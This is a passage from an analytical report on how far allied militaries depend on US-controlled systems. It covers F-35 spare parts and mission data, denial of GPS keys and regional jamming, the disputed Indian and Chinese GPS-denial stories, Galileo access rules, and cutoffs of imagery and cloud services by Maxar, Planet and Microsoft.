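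Other customers would find it harder. Some countries send staff to help produce and test the files, while others only receive finished ones, according to Mid Bay News (2026). Countries in the second group would have few people with experience of making files to replace their ageing ones.

### One stock of parts for every customer

F-35 operators draw most spare parts from a common global pool instead of keeping separate national stocks. In 2019 Congress's auditors at GAO reported that the American services share this pool with foreign partners and customers, and that the prime contractor manages it. The Dutch government confirmed that this principle still applied in a letter of 3 November 2026, which answered questions about a news report that China had obtained sensitive F-35 parts. The letter is reproduced in 1848.nl's *Schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht ‘Problemen voor de F-35’*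 (2026).

Under a 2012 programme decision, parts in the pool belong to the US government until they are fitted to an aircraft (GAO, *F-35 Sustainment*, 2026). Some are nevertheless stored abroad. In 2017, the Pentagon chose the Netherlands and Australia as regional centres for F-35 equipment (Mehta, *Netherlands, Australia selected to house F-35 parts*, 2017). In a serious crisis, a country with such a warehouse might be tempted to keep the parts in it, but it would be taking American property, some of which might be meant for another ally.

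The Joint Program Office appears to have the most say over who gets a scarce part, and it is now revising the rules for allocating parts. But the members have agreed on nearly a hundred rules for sharing costs, and any departure from those needs the consent of every country affected. Lockheed Martin does much of the daily work, and GAO noted that its staff had at times been able to move government-owned parts without prior authorisation.

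This system works poorly even when nobody is withholding support. In the 2025 fiscal year American F-35s could fly at least one of their assigned missions only 44 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent in 2021, and could perform all their missions only 25 per cent of the time. Some of the latest fall came from late software rather than problems with parts, because the services had accepted new aircraft that could not yet perform missions. GAO's figures cover only American jets, so foreign fleets may do better or worse.

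Repairs are another weak point. In 2023 more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair, according to Shephard Media's *GAO report reveals critical F-35 maintenance challenges impacting US fighter readiness*. GAO's 2026 audit gives no newer figure, but it says the programme office still regards slow repair as a root cause of poor readiness and plans to spend money on the backlog. Military mechanics also lack the technical data to repair serious corrosion without the contractor's help.

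The programme office wants the fleet to be mission capable 80 per cent of the time by 2030. It estimates that this will cost about $13.7 billion more than the American services had planned to spend, and expects readiness to fall further before it improves. Money may not be enough, because a 2025 study by the contractor found 48 parts, including the canopy, that suppliers could not make fast enough.

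A country without access to the pool would start from this position and then lose its deliveries of parts. It could take working parts from grounded jets, but every jet it stripped would be harder to return to service. Trevithick and Rogoway think buying parts on a grey market or smuggling them would be extremely difficult, because even small components have to fit precisely. The country also could not repair the jet's sealed electronic boxes, and maintaining the stealth coating requires specialised equipment.

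### A timeline for a fleet cut off today

A hypothetical country has 40 F-35s, of which 20 are usable on the day American support ends. If shortages then grounded 5 per cent of the remaining usable jets every month, even after mechanics had swapped parts between aircraft, the country would have about 17 usable jets after three months and 11 after a year. If the monthly loss were 10 per cent, it would have about 15 after three months and 6 after a year.

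Both rates are assumptions, because nobody has published a real one. Heavy flying would use up parts faster. A government could make its stock last longer by grounding most of the fleet, but its pilots would get less training. The readiness of Afghanistan's AC-208s fell much faster than either rate in 2021, partly because of war damage.

Every entry in the table is an estimate.

| Time since cut-off | Estimated state of the fleet | Estimated value in combat |
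|---|---|---|
| First day | Nearly every jet that worked the day before still works, but deliveries stop | Little change, unless Washington also withdraws intelligence and communications |
| First month | Slightly fewer usable jets, and mechanics begin stripping grounded ones | Still good against an opponent that changes little, and falling against one that keeps changing its radars |
| First year | Perhaps 30 to 55 per cent of the jets that were usable at the start | Useful for patrols and against weak air defences, but risky against modern ones |

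The first day could be much worse if the United States also withdrew its other support. A long-range mission also needs target information, satellite communications and missiles, and many allies depend on the United States for all of these. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, has argued that a country in that position has bigger problems than its dependence on ODIN and mission data. Trevithick and Rogoway expect that the United States might also block a customer's access to military communications networks. An air force that had planned to fight with American help might then have working jets that it could not use as planned.

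### What happened to other fleets

Iran's F-14s are the best-known case of an air force that kept American fighters flying without American support. Iran had received 79 of them before the 1979 revolution ended the alliance. It used them throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and some were still flying decades later. Iran stripped some jets to repair others, and it also manufactured and smuggled in parts. Outside estimates of how many jets it could fly during the war range from a handful to several dozen.

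This suggests that the last F-35s in a fleet could fly for much longer than a year. But the F-14 was designed around 1970, and Iranian engineers could take it apart and gradually learn to maintain it. It did not depend on a global parts pool or logistics network, and Iran had bought a large stock of spares with the aircraft. An F-35 operator would have fewer parts at home and many more components it could not open. Iran's fleet is better evidence of how long a few jets might keep flying than of how well they would fight a modern opponent.

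Ukraine's F-16s are a closer comparison for mission data. In 2024 an American squadron at Eglin reprogrammed the jamming equipment on F-16s that European countries were giving to Ukraine. Press reports in March 2025 said that updates for the jammers had stopped when Washington suspended its aid. The Aviationist reported that Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, had told the German newspaper Bild that the United States had restricted Ukraine's F-16s, apparently referring to the same interruption. The aircraft continued to fly, as one would expect of jets with ageing data, but the suspension lasted only a little over a week, which is too short to show much about how quickly the danger to pilots would have grown.

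Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme in 2019 shows how thoroughly Washington can exclude a partner, but not how long a fleet would last without support, because Turkey had no F-35s at home. Turkey was one of the eight partner countries that the mission data unit at Eglin was set up to support, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Partner Support Complex Activated at Eglin*, and Turkish companies had been major suppliers for years. Besides withholding the aircraft, Washington blocked deliveries of parts that Turkey had paid for and removed Turkish companies from the supply chain. Making parts for the F-35 gives a country some influence, but it did not prevent Turkey's exclusion.

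Israel's F-35I fleet would probably stay useful longest. Israel is allowed to install its own software, operate outside ALIS and ODIN, and do the most demanding level of maintenance independently, a combination of rights that no other customer has won, according to Trevithick and Rogoway. It is still well short of complete independence. It has to get spare parts from abroad, although it seems to have some extra access to them, and it is on the American list of countries that pay for mission data support at Eglin.

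### The operators' reply

Governments that fly the F-35 say they can use it whenever they like. Lord Coaker, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that Britain has "Freedom of Action" to operate its jets when and where it chooses, without a third party's permission, according to UK Defence Journal. Lockheed Martin says that software updates are optional and that a jet still works if its owner postpones one.

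These statements are probably true, but they don't establish how long a fleet could operate after support stopped. A customer who postpones an update can install it later only if Washington hasn't cut them off. UK Defence Journal itself concludes that Britain's independence is real in the short term, but that its reliance on American data and industry could gradually limit how it uses the jets.

The Dutch defence ministry was more specific in a reply to a member of parliament. It claimed full operational sovereignty over its American weapons, with one exception. The aircraft would become less available if the United States blocked spare parts, according to Up in the Sky's *Topmilitair* (2026). The ministry also said that the United States had not previously used software locks, geofences or other restrictions. Its reply matches the timeline on spare parts but is more optimistic about mission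 data, since it names parts as the only thing whose loss would matter.

### Could an operator jailbreak the jet?

Dutch state secretary Gijs Tuinman was about to leave office when he made his jailbreak remark in February 2026. According to Digi24's *Un oficial olandez sugerează modificarea software-ului avioanelor F-35, „ca la un iPhone”*, he was complaining that American control of the software made adding European missiles to the aircraft too slow. Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage*, by contrast, cites Britain's integration of non-American weapons as evidence that its customers are independent.

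Patrick Bolder, a retired Dutch air force officer at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, called the remark imprudent. He pointed out that the F-35 depends on several systems under American control, including its logistics, so changing one piece of software would not free it. But he agreed with Tuinman that Europe depends too heavily on the United States, and thought European countries should press for the right to add their own weapons.

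A successful jailbreak could let an operator load software and perhaps mission data that Washington had not approved. It would be most useful to a country that already had trained programmers, good intelligence on enemy radars and somewhere to test the result. But analysts cited in Fakti.bg's *Computer brain! F-35 software can be jailbroken like an iPhone* noted that it would not provide spare parts, and they expected Lockheed Martin to take legal action. *Olanda susține posibilitatea „piratării” codului sursă al avionului F-35*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, raises the longer-term possibility that Washington might exclude the modified jets from future updates, leaving them frozen in their current state.

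A jailbreak would therefore make little sense while American support continued, because it could provoke the cut-off it was meant to survive. It might be worth trying once support had ended, when the operator would have little left to lose but less time to find out whether the method worked.

Tuinman thought the Americans also had reasons to avoid a break. According to Antena 3's *Olanda susține că e posibilă “piratarea” codului sursă al avionului F-35*, he said that the British make Rolls-Royce engines for the F-35 and that the Americans need them too. He was partly right. The American company Pratt & Whitney makes the main engine, but Rolls-Royce makes the lift system that allows one version, the F-35B, to land vertically. Britain therefore has more to bargain with than the Netherlands, because a long quarrel with it could hurt the US Marine Corps, which flies the F-35B.

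The commander of the Dutch armed forces, General Onno Eichelsheim, soon ruled out the idea for the time being, saying that it did not seem at all wise and that cooperation with the United States was good enough. Tuinman said that even without updates, the F-35 in its current state was a better aircraft than the alternatives. That may well be true in the first months after a cut-off, but it becomes less likely as the mission data ages and the parts run out.

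## Who can deny satellite navigation to an army?

The United States runs GPS, so it can deny an ally the encrypted military signal by not renewing the ally's keys. It cannot switch off the open civilian signal for just one country, because the satellites broadcast that signal to everyone. But anyone with a suitable transmitter can jam it over a limited area, and armies on both sides of a war often do.

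### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance. A GPS signal from directly overhead takes about 67 milliseconds to travel some 20,000 km.

The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of one millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore has to work out its clock error along with its position. For each satellite i, it uses the equation:

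measured distanceᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

Here x, y and z are the receiver's coordinates, xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the satellite's, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

A GPS receiver transmits nothing, so the US Space Force does not know who is using GPS. A Starlink dish, by contrast, has to request a connection from the network, which SpaceX can refuse. The Space Force also could not cut off a single country by turning off satellites as they passed over, because each satellite covers more than a third of the Earth's surface at a time and neighbouring countries would lose its signal too.

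### Errors for everybody

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate worldwide, using a feature called Selective Availability that it activated on 25 March 1990. The feature made the satellites' clocks vary slightly from the true time, and the satellites could also broadcast false data about their orbits, according to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995). A clock error of a third of a microsecond makes a distance measurement wrong by 100 metres, roughly the accuracy civilians got. Military receivers with the right keys could remove the errors.

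President Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) announced on 1 May 2000 that the degradation would end at midnight and that civilian positions would become up to ten times more accurate. Lopez, writing for FlightGlobal, put the new error at 10 metres or less. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) predicted an error within 12 metres more than 95 per cent of the time and within 6 metres about half the time.

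Selective Availability had already lost much of its value. The United States had turned it off during the 1991 Gulf War because many of its own troops were using civilian receivers. Other countries had also learned to correct the error it introduced. A ground station at a precisely known position can measure the GPS error and broadcast a correction, and by 2000, 34 countries had networks of radio beacons doing this.

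Lopez reported that the Pentagon kept White House approval to bring the errors back in a particular region. But in 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. The page *Selective Availability* on the official GPS website says the United States has "no intent" ever to use the feature again.

### What an ally loses when its keys lapse

GPS also broadcasts encrypted signals for American forces and the allies Washington authorises. To use any GPS signal, a receiver has to match a rapid sequence of ones and zeros that the satellite sends. The civilian sequence is public, but a receiver needs the current secret key to match the military ones. The encryption also protects military users against spoofing, in which an enemy broadcasts false navigation signals, because an enemy without the key cannot produce the right sequence.

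The United States issues the keys and replaces them periodically. If it stopped supplying them to an ally, the ally's receivers would work normally until their current keys expired. They would then have to use the open signal, if their designers had allowed for that. A pilot might notice little difference in peacetime, since the open signal is accurate to within a few metres, but in a war the receiver would be much easier to jam or mislead. A guided bomb that lost GPS entirely could still steer by inertial navigation, which estimates position from measured movement, but its error would grow throughout the flight.

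Cutting off an ally before its keys expired would presumably be harder. If several countries used the same key, Washington would have to give all the others a new one first. How it divides keys among its allies is not public.

The newest military signal is M-code. According to Breaking Defense (2026), its development began in 1999, and the older signals, including the encrypted P(Y) code, were vulnerable to jamming and spoofing. M-code concentrates its power away from the middle of the band, where the civilian signal is strongest, so American forces can jam the civilian signal in a war zone with less harm to their own military signal.

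Some allies may have to wait years for M-code even if Washington is willing to share it. In September 2024 GAO reported that the microchips and cards that process the signal were only nearing final tests, after years of delay. Older cards were running short because makers could no longer produce some of them and arms exports were using up the supply, according to Defense One's *Pentagon may find itself short of GPS receivers, GAO reports* (2024). The new ground control system was so late that in March 2026 the Pentagon was considering cancelling it, according to SOFX's *Space Force eyes canceling GPS ground system while M-code remains undelivered*.

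### Why jamming is easy

GPS signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A satellite sends its civilian signal towards Earth with an effective power of about 500 watts. A one-watt jammer with a clear line of sight would match the satellite's signal strength at a receiver around 900 km away. At 29 km, the jammer's signal would be a thousand times stronger, enough to stop many ordinary receivers from locking on. Hills and the curve of the Earth shorten these distances for troops on the ground but protect aircraft much less.

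This Day in Tech History's *GPS Gets Less Selective* links the end of Selective Availability to a new American ability to deny GPS in one area without affecting the rest of the world or American systems. That ability would have made a deliberate worldwide error unnecessary.

| Method | Who can use it | Effect on ordinary receivers | Effect on receivers with valid keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate error | The United States, until it stopped in 2000 | Error of about 100 m everywhere | Little, because they could remove it |
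| Withholding keys | The United States | None | Loss of the encrypted signal once the keys expire |
| Local jamming | Anyone with a transmitter | Loss of the signal within range | Depends on the jammer's power and frequencies |

### Did Washington deny India GPS in 1999?

Many Indian accounts trace the country's own navigation system to the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions in Indian-held Kashmir. India supposedly asked the United States for GPS data on the area and was refused.

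The story traces back to a newspaper article published fifteen years after the war. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* attributes it to The Times of India of 5 April 2014, the day after India launched its second navigation satellite. The story appeared two weeks later in a blog post, Brown Pundits' *Kargil War* (2014), and in nearly the same words in Deccan Chronicle's *How Kargil war with Pak propelled India to elite space club* in 2016. Their shared wording includes no name, date or document.

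An article from the Indian research group C3S follows the claim with a quotation from S. Ramakrishnan, the director of a major Indian space centre. But he was speaking generally when he said that "some countries can deny you the service in times of conflict". When a reader asked Lele (2016), a specialist at an Indian defence institute, whether the refusal had happened, he replied that there was no public official information, only a few media references. In *Why India Decided To Develop Its Own 'GPS', The NavIC*, Gopalaswamy (2020) repeated the story but also found "no official record".

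Indian aircraft used GPS during the war. *Air War at the Top of the World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) reports that MiG-21 pilots bombed at night using stopwatches and GPS receivers, and that other squadrons replaced manual dive-bombing with GPS-aided bombing, which was more accurate and could be done from safer heights. A longer study by the same writer, Benjamin Lambeth, as quoted by the blog Canary Trap, reports that only one squadron had GPS when the fighting began. The title of Chauhan's interview with a retired air vice marshal, *'GPS fixed in fighter aircraft for 1st time in Kargil war'*, also suggests that receivers were added during the war. The air force is unlikely to have fitted them then if no signal was available.

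Washington might instead have refused to share intelligence. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) claims that India wanted GPS to reveal where the Pakistani army was. A GPS receiver finds only its own position, so India would have needed satellite images or other intelligence for that. India might also have asked for the encrypted GPS signal. A refusal would have been unsurprising, since India was not an American ally and had tested nuclear weapons the year before.

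The story could also be a muddled memory of Selective Availability, which was still adding errors to GPS signals in 1999. In *Ch 7. IRNSS/NAVIC*, Rao connects Selective Availability with India's difficulties during the war. A private refusal is therefore possible but unproven, and the stronger claim that the United States switched off GPS over Kargil is almost certainly false.

India's later negotiations are a better-documented reason for building its own system. Gopalaswamy describes talks about joining Europe's Galileo, which failed partly because India worried about Chinese involvement and about who else would get the data. Russia then agreed to share GLONASS data accurate enough for military use, but not the "precision codes" that missiles needed.

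India approved its own navigation system, now called NavIC, in May 2006. It covers India and up to about 1,500 km beyond its borders, with an open service for civilians and an encrypted one for the armed forces. India launched the first satellite on 1 July 2013, according to eoPortal's *IRNSS (Indian Regional Navigational Satellite System)*.

India's own satellite navigation system, NavIC, has not yet ended its army's dependence on foreign systems. All three imported atomic clocks on the first satellite failed, and the launch of its replacement failed in August 2017. India's science minister later told parliament that only four of 11 satellites could provide positions, ThePrint reported. The system needs at least four to work, according to The Space Review. In 2026 the atomic clock on another satellite, IRNSS-1F, stopped. If that satellite was one of the four, NavIC no longer had enough satellites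 to provide positions on its own.

### Did China lose GPS in 1996?

The Chinese story concerns missiles that China fired into the sea near Taiwan in March 1996, shortly before the island's first direct presidential election. The oldest known version appeared more than a decade later in Chan's South China Morning Post article, *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. Her source, an unnamed retired military official, said that China fired three missiles, that the first hit its target, and that "we lost track of the second and the third". Chan wrote that this was the first time a senior officer had said that Washington had denied China GPS.

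Some of the details are wrong. Chan's article places all three missiles near the northern port of Keelung. According to a US naval intelligence assessment reproduced in Tsai and Li's *Chinese Exercise*, China fired two missiles towards the southern area and one towards the northern on 8 March, and a fourth on 13 March. The article also attributes the crisis to a proposal by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, for "state-to-state" relations with China. Lee made that proposal in 1999, but the crisis began with his visit to the United States in 1995. These mistakes may have been the reporter's, but they make it harder to trust the rest of a story that depends on one person's memory.

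The assessment mentions neither GPS nor lost missiles, though American intelligence officers would have had little reason to reveal a secret jamming operation. It does refer to press reports that the missiles sent technical data to Chinese ground stations. If they did, the stations could have lost track of the missiles because that link failed, even if GPS was working normally.

A later account, Huanqiu's *96年我2枚导弹发射失败 GPS疑被美军做手脚*, went further and said that the American military had definitely interfered, but it said only that a sudden loss of GPS "may" have caused the failures. In 2021 the South China Morning Post's *Was China's military modernisation driven by its 'humiliation' in 1996?* mentioned only "suggestions" of deliberate disruption.

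If the United States had cut the satellite signal itself, ships, aircraft and scientific stations across the region should have noticed. When it ended Selective Availability, every satellite stopped adding the error within a minute or two, and *Data From the First Week* shows the change in records from stations around the world, including one in Wuhan. An international network of such stations already existed in 1996, but none of these accounts cites a record from it. A jammer on an American ship could have had a more local effect, so the story is possible but very weakly supported.

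Huanqiu makes a similar claim about the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. It says the ship stopped because Washington had turned off GPS around it. This claim is even less convincing, because a crew that loses GPS can still steer by compass and the stars.

China had the idea for its own system, BeiDou, before either incident. Xinmin Weekly (2020) traces it to the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces showed what GPS could do. Two senior officials then urged the military leadership to build a Chinese system. Engineers had an overall plan by early 1993, and the government approved the project in 1994, two years before the missile firings. The events of 1996 may have strengthened support for it.

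BeiDou served China from 2000, the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and the world from 2020. In the first version, a user's terminal had to send a request to a ground station, which calculated the terminal's position and sent it back. The operator could therefore have refused service to a particular terminal, much as SpaceX can. Today's BeiDou broadcasts one-way signals like those of GPS, but it has kept a two-way message service.

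### Galileo and the British exception

Galileo, the European Union's system, has an open signal and an encrypted one for governments, the Public Regulated Service. A 2011 EU law gives member states unlimited and uninterrupted access to the encrypted service. Each country that uses it has a national authority that decides which of its police, soldiers or emergency services may have receivers.

The Council, where the EU's member governments meet, decides whether to restrict Galileo for security reasons. Under a 2021 decision, it must agree unanimously on instructions to the agency that runs the system. In an emergency, the EU's foreign policy chief can give provisional instructions, which the Council must then confirm, change or cancel. A member state could therefore veto a lasting measure against itself, which no American ally can do with GPS.

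Britain lost that protection when it left the EU. It had helped to pay for Galileo and to write the rule that a non-member needs a special agreement to use the encrypted service, and a British company had built important parts of the satellites. In 2018 the European Commission excluded British companies from some of the security work, and Theresa May's government announced that British forces would not use Galileo. The government paid for studies of a British system but dropped the plan in 2020. British phones still receive Galileo's open signal, which would be as hard for the EU to deny to one country as GPS would be for the United States.

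### Using several systems at once

An army can protect itself against one government denying it satellite navigation by using receivers that work with several systems. Huanqiu described Chinese precision weapons that used both GPS and GLONASS before BeiDou was ready, and predicted that later ones would combine BeiDou with GPS. In July 2025, after Iran's war with Israel, the Iranian deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, said GPS disruption was pushing his country towards alternatives such as BeiDou. He was talking mainly about civilian uses, and armies rarely publish which signals their weapons receive.

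A second system is less useful against jamming. GPS, Galileo and BeiDou all have open signals centred on 1575.42 megahertz, so one jammer can block all three. A receiver that also uses GLONASS or other frequencies forces the enemy to jam more of the spectrum. It can also compare the systems and flag one that suddenly gives a different position. But adding BeiDou's open signal to an allied weapon would not replace lost GPS keys, because China controls who may use BeiDou's encrypted service. In July 2026, Breaking Defense reported that GPS's usefulness in a contested area still depended on fielding the new M-code receivers in large numbers.

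### When the operator is a government

Users of an open navigation signal have no account or monthly bill, so the operator cannot suspend them for breaking its terms. They also have no contract to enforce if the service gets worse. Any change to the broadcast affects millions of people, and scientists can record it independently. In the Starshield dispute, by contrast, the best evidence was in SpaceX's own logs.

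Encrypted signals let a government cut off particular users, as SpaceX can, though less selectively and more slowly. Washington could decline to renew one ally's keys, possibly without anyone outside the two governments hearing about it, but the ally would know which government had made the decision.

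## Which imagery and cloud companies have cut off armies at war?

In March 2025 the American satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian accounts on an imagery portal because the US government, which paid for the portal, told it to. That September Microsoft disabled storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, apparently by its own choice. In 2026 Planet Labs, another American satellite company, withheld pictures of the Middle East during the war with Iran, and later said Washington had asked it to. In each case someone publicly explained the decision within days, whereas nobody has yet publicly explained the Starshield speed caps.

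### From the satellite to the analyst

A commercial satellite photographs a place when a customer orders it or as part of the company's routine coverage. The satellite sends the data to a ground station, where computers correct the picture, match it to a map and add it to a catalogue. An army with its own contract downloads the picture from the company. Ukraine instead got Maxar's pictures through a US government programme. The government buys images in bulk, and its National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) shares them with approved users, including some foreign ones, through a portal called GEGD.

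The US government can order American satellite companies to stop photographing an area, or stop selling the pictures, while it considers this necessary for national security or foreign policy. It exercises this power, called shutter control, through the licence a company needs from the Commerce Department to operate an imaging satellite. Rules adopted in 2020 largely exempt satellites whose pictures are no better than those foreign companies sell, since buyers would go abroad. No wartime use of shutter control is publicly known. Since the 1990s, however, a standing limit has barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel sharper than those available from foreign firms. In 2020 the government relaxed that limit from two metres per pixel to 40 centimetres.

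A government that has bought imagery can also stop sharing it, without using its licensing powers. A company can delay or refuse a sale on its own, as far as its contracts allow.

In October 2001, when American forces began bombing Afghanistan, the agency that later became the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite in service, instead of relying on a shutter-control order. It paid the owner, Space Imaging, about $1.9 million a month and let the deal lapse after roughly two months. News organisations could have challenged a shutter-control order in court as a restriction on the press, but they had little hope of challenging a purchase. Critics called it "checkbook shutter control". The purchase worked because Ikonos had almost no competition. Today the government would have to buy exclusive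 rights from several American companies, and foreign ones might refuse to sell.

### Ukraine loses its accounts

The United States suspended aid and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025, after President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the White House on 28 February. RBC-Ukraine reported that the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had confirmed the intelligence pause. On 7 March the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi reported that Ukrainian users could no longer log in to GEGD.

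Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025) reports that the users had received notices saying their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request" and telling them to reset their passwords. This was probably a standard message for ordinary account problems, since a new password could not restore access that the US government had blocked. An analyst who saw only the notice might well have mistaken the cut-off for a technical fault.

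NGA told reporters the same day that it had "temporarily suspended" access (AFP, *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv*, 2025), citing the administration's directive on support to Ukraine (Breaking Defense, *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery*, 2025). Arab News reported that Maxar had disabled the access but said the government had made the decision. The next day Maxar (2025) added that Ukraine was "not a direct Maxar customer" and that nothing had changed for governments that were. Maxar had little room to refuse because the accounts belonged to its customer's programme.

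Ukraine still had other sources. Several people in the industry told Breaking Defense that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites and buys commercial images, had not stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine. An ally could therefore presumably have bought pictures and passed them on. CNN reported that Ukraine was still receiving some American intelligence, and France said it was still sharing its own. Ukraine also had access to the Finnish company ICEYE's radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night. A Ukrainian charity had arranged this access in 2022 with donated money.

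Users began to regain access to the portal on 12 March, a day after talks between American and Ukrainian officials ended the wider suspension, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). They had been shut out for about five days.

The damage is hard to establish. Russian forces retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, that same week. Some Ukrainian officers told journalists that people had died because of the missing intelligence. That may be true, but Russian troops had been putting pressure on the Ukrainians there for months, and their drones were already hitting the main supply road. The pause also covered much more than commercial pictures. Over a few days, losing missile warnings and target data for long-range rockets probably mattered more than losing the portal, because analysts could still use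 pictures they had already downloaded. No published study separates these effects.

### Planet withholds the Middle East

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet normally released its sharpest pictures within hours of taking them, but in early March it imposed a 96-hour delay for the Middle East and the following week extended it to two weeks. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the company said it had consulted experts "inside and outside of government" and decided to keep adversaries from using its pictures to attack allied personnel and civilians. Vantor, the renamed imagery business of Maxar, was also delaying or blocking images.

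On 4 April Planet told customers by email that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. This time it attributed the decision to the US government, which had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily" withhold pictures of a designated area, according to the email quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The restriction applied retroactively to pictures taken since 9 March and came with what Planet called a "managed access model", The Wire (2026) reported.

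Replacing the delay with an indefinite hold also hid evidence of damage. A picture of aircraft on a runway is useful for targeting for a few hours, perhaps a day, so even the four-day delay removed most of its value. But a two-week-old picture still shows a cratered runway or a destroyed building. The indefinite hold therefore denied Iran an easy way to check what its missiles had hit, and everyone else a way to check what American and Israeli bombs had hit. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) described the effect on reporters, who use such pictures to test official claims.

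KeepTrack (2026), a website about satellites, stressed that the government had asked Planet rather than ordered it. A company can legally decline a request, but Planet and Vantor both sell to the US government, which also licenses them and might have used shutter control if they had refused. A request also lets officials avoid issuing a formal order that a court could review.

Planet's policy was meant to keep its images from Iran, which could otherwise have found them in the press or bought them through an intermediary. No allied army is known to have lost access to them because of the policy. Iran may have had other suppliers, since Washington has no licensing power over Chinese or Russian satellites.

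### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's decision to cut off part of Israel's military is the clearest case of a company doing so on its own initiative. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported, in a joint investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit comparable to America's National Security Agency, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. A later Guardian article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, said the project began after a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sources in the unit described the ambition as "a million calls an hour".

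The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that officers could replay and analyse the calls, and that intelligence sources said the calls were used to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian article, Microsoft (2025) hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look again, noting that its standard terms prohibited the use the article described. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some subscriptions held by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft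 review*, cited the ban on mass surveillance of civilians in Microsoft's terms of service but did not name the unit.

Microsoft reached this conclusion by examining its own accounts, emails and internal documents, because its customer privacy rules barred investigators from the ministry's data, including any recorded calls. The records supported parts of the newspaper's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information the company could not access. Microsoft relied on a newspaper to learn what its customer was doing, whereas SpaceX can detect a fast-moving dish on its own network.

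Microsoft's own staff may have contributed to the problem. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether the branch had told headquarters enough about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Microsoft temporarily put the branch under its French subsidiary. The company did not mention the departure in its final account, published in June.

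Microsoft disabled only some of the services it provided to the ministry. It kept working on Israel's cybersecurity, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the company still provides the ministry with software, Azure and AI services such as translation. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services in line with the terms.

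Microsoft probably acted too late to deprive Unit 8200 of its recordings. As much as 8,000 terabytes had been in a Dutch data centre, but sources told The Guardian that the unit moved the data out of the country in early August, within days of the first article. Microsoft acted more than six weeks later. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. CBS News noted that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to The Guardian's questions. Unit 8200 lost some tools and had to rebuild its system elsewhere, but nobody has shown that its operations stopped in the meantime.

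### A contract that forbids a cut-off

Israel had tried to rule out this kind of decision four years earlier. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The Israeli Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* lists the defence ministry and the armed forces as partners. According to a +972 report republished by The Wire, which draws on leaked finance ministry documents, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of the services even if that use breaks their own rules. Officials had worried that employees, shareholders or a foreign court might push the companies into leaving.

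| | Microsoft's agreements | Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Microsoft's standard terms, including a ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Israel may use any service if it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology |
| Suspension for breaking the supplier's rules | Microsoft did it in September 2025 | Forbidden, with financial penalties |
| Place of storage | Partly the Netherlands and Ireland | Data centres in Israel |
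| Publicity | Standard terms are public | Confidential |

The companies have not confirmed these terms. Google said that "nothing has changed" in what it had always said about the contract, and declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Evidence beyond the leak also points to a ban on cutting off service. When a reporter asked in 2021 whether the companies could shut their services down, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the finance ministry, replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." He added that they could not refuse service to particular government bodies, according to Communications Today. The Intercept (2024) also found that Nimbus ran under "adjusted" terms of service, and cited a Google lawyer's warning that the company would have to accept a non-negotiable contract favouring the government.

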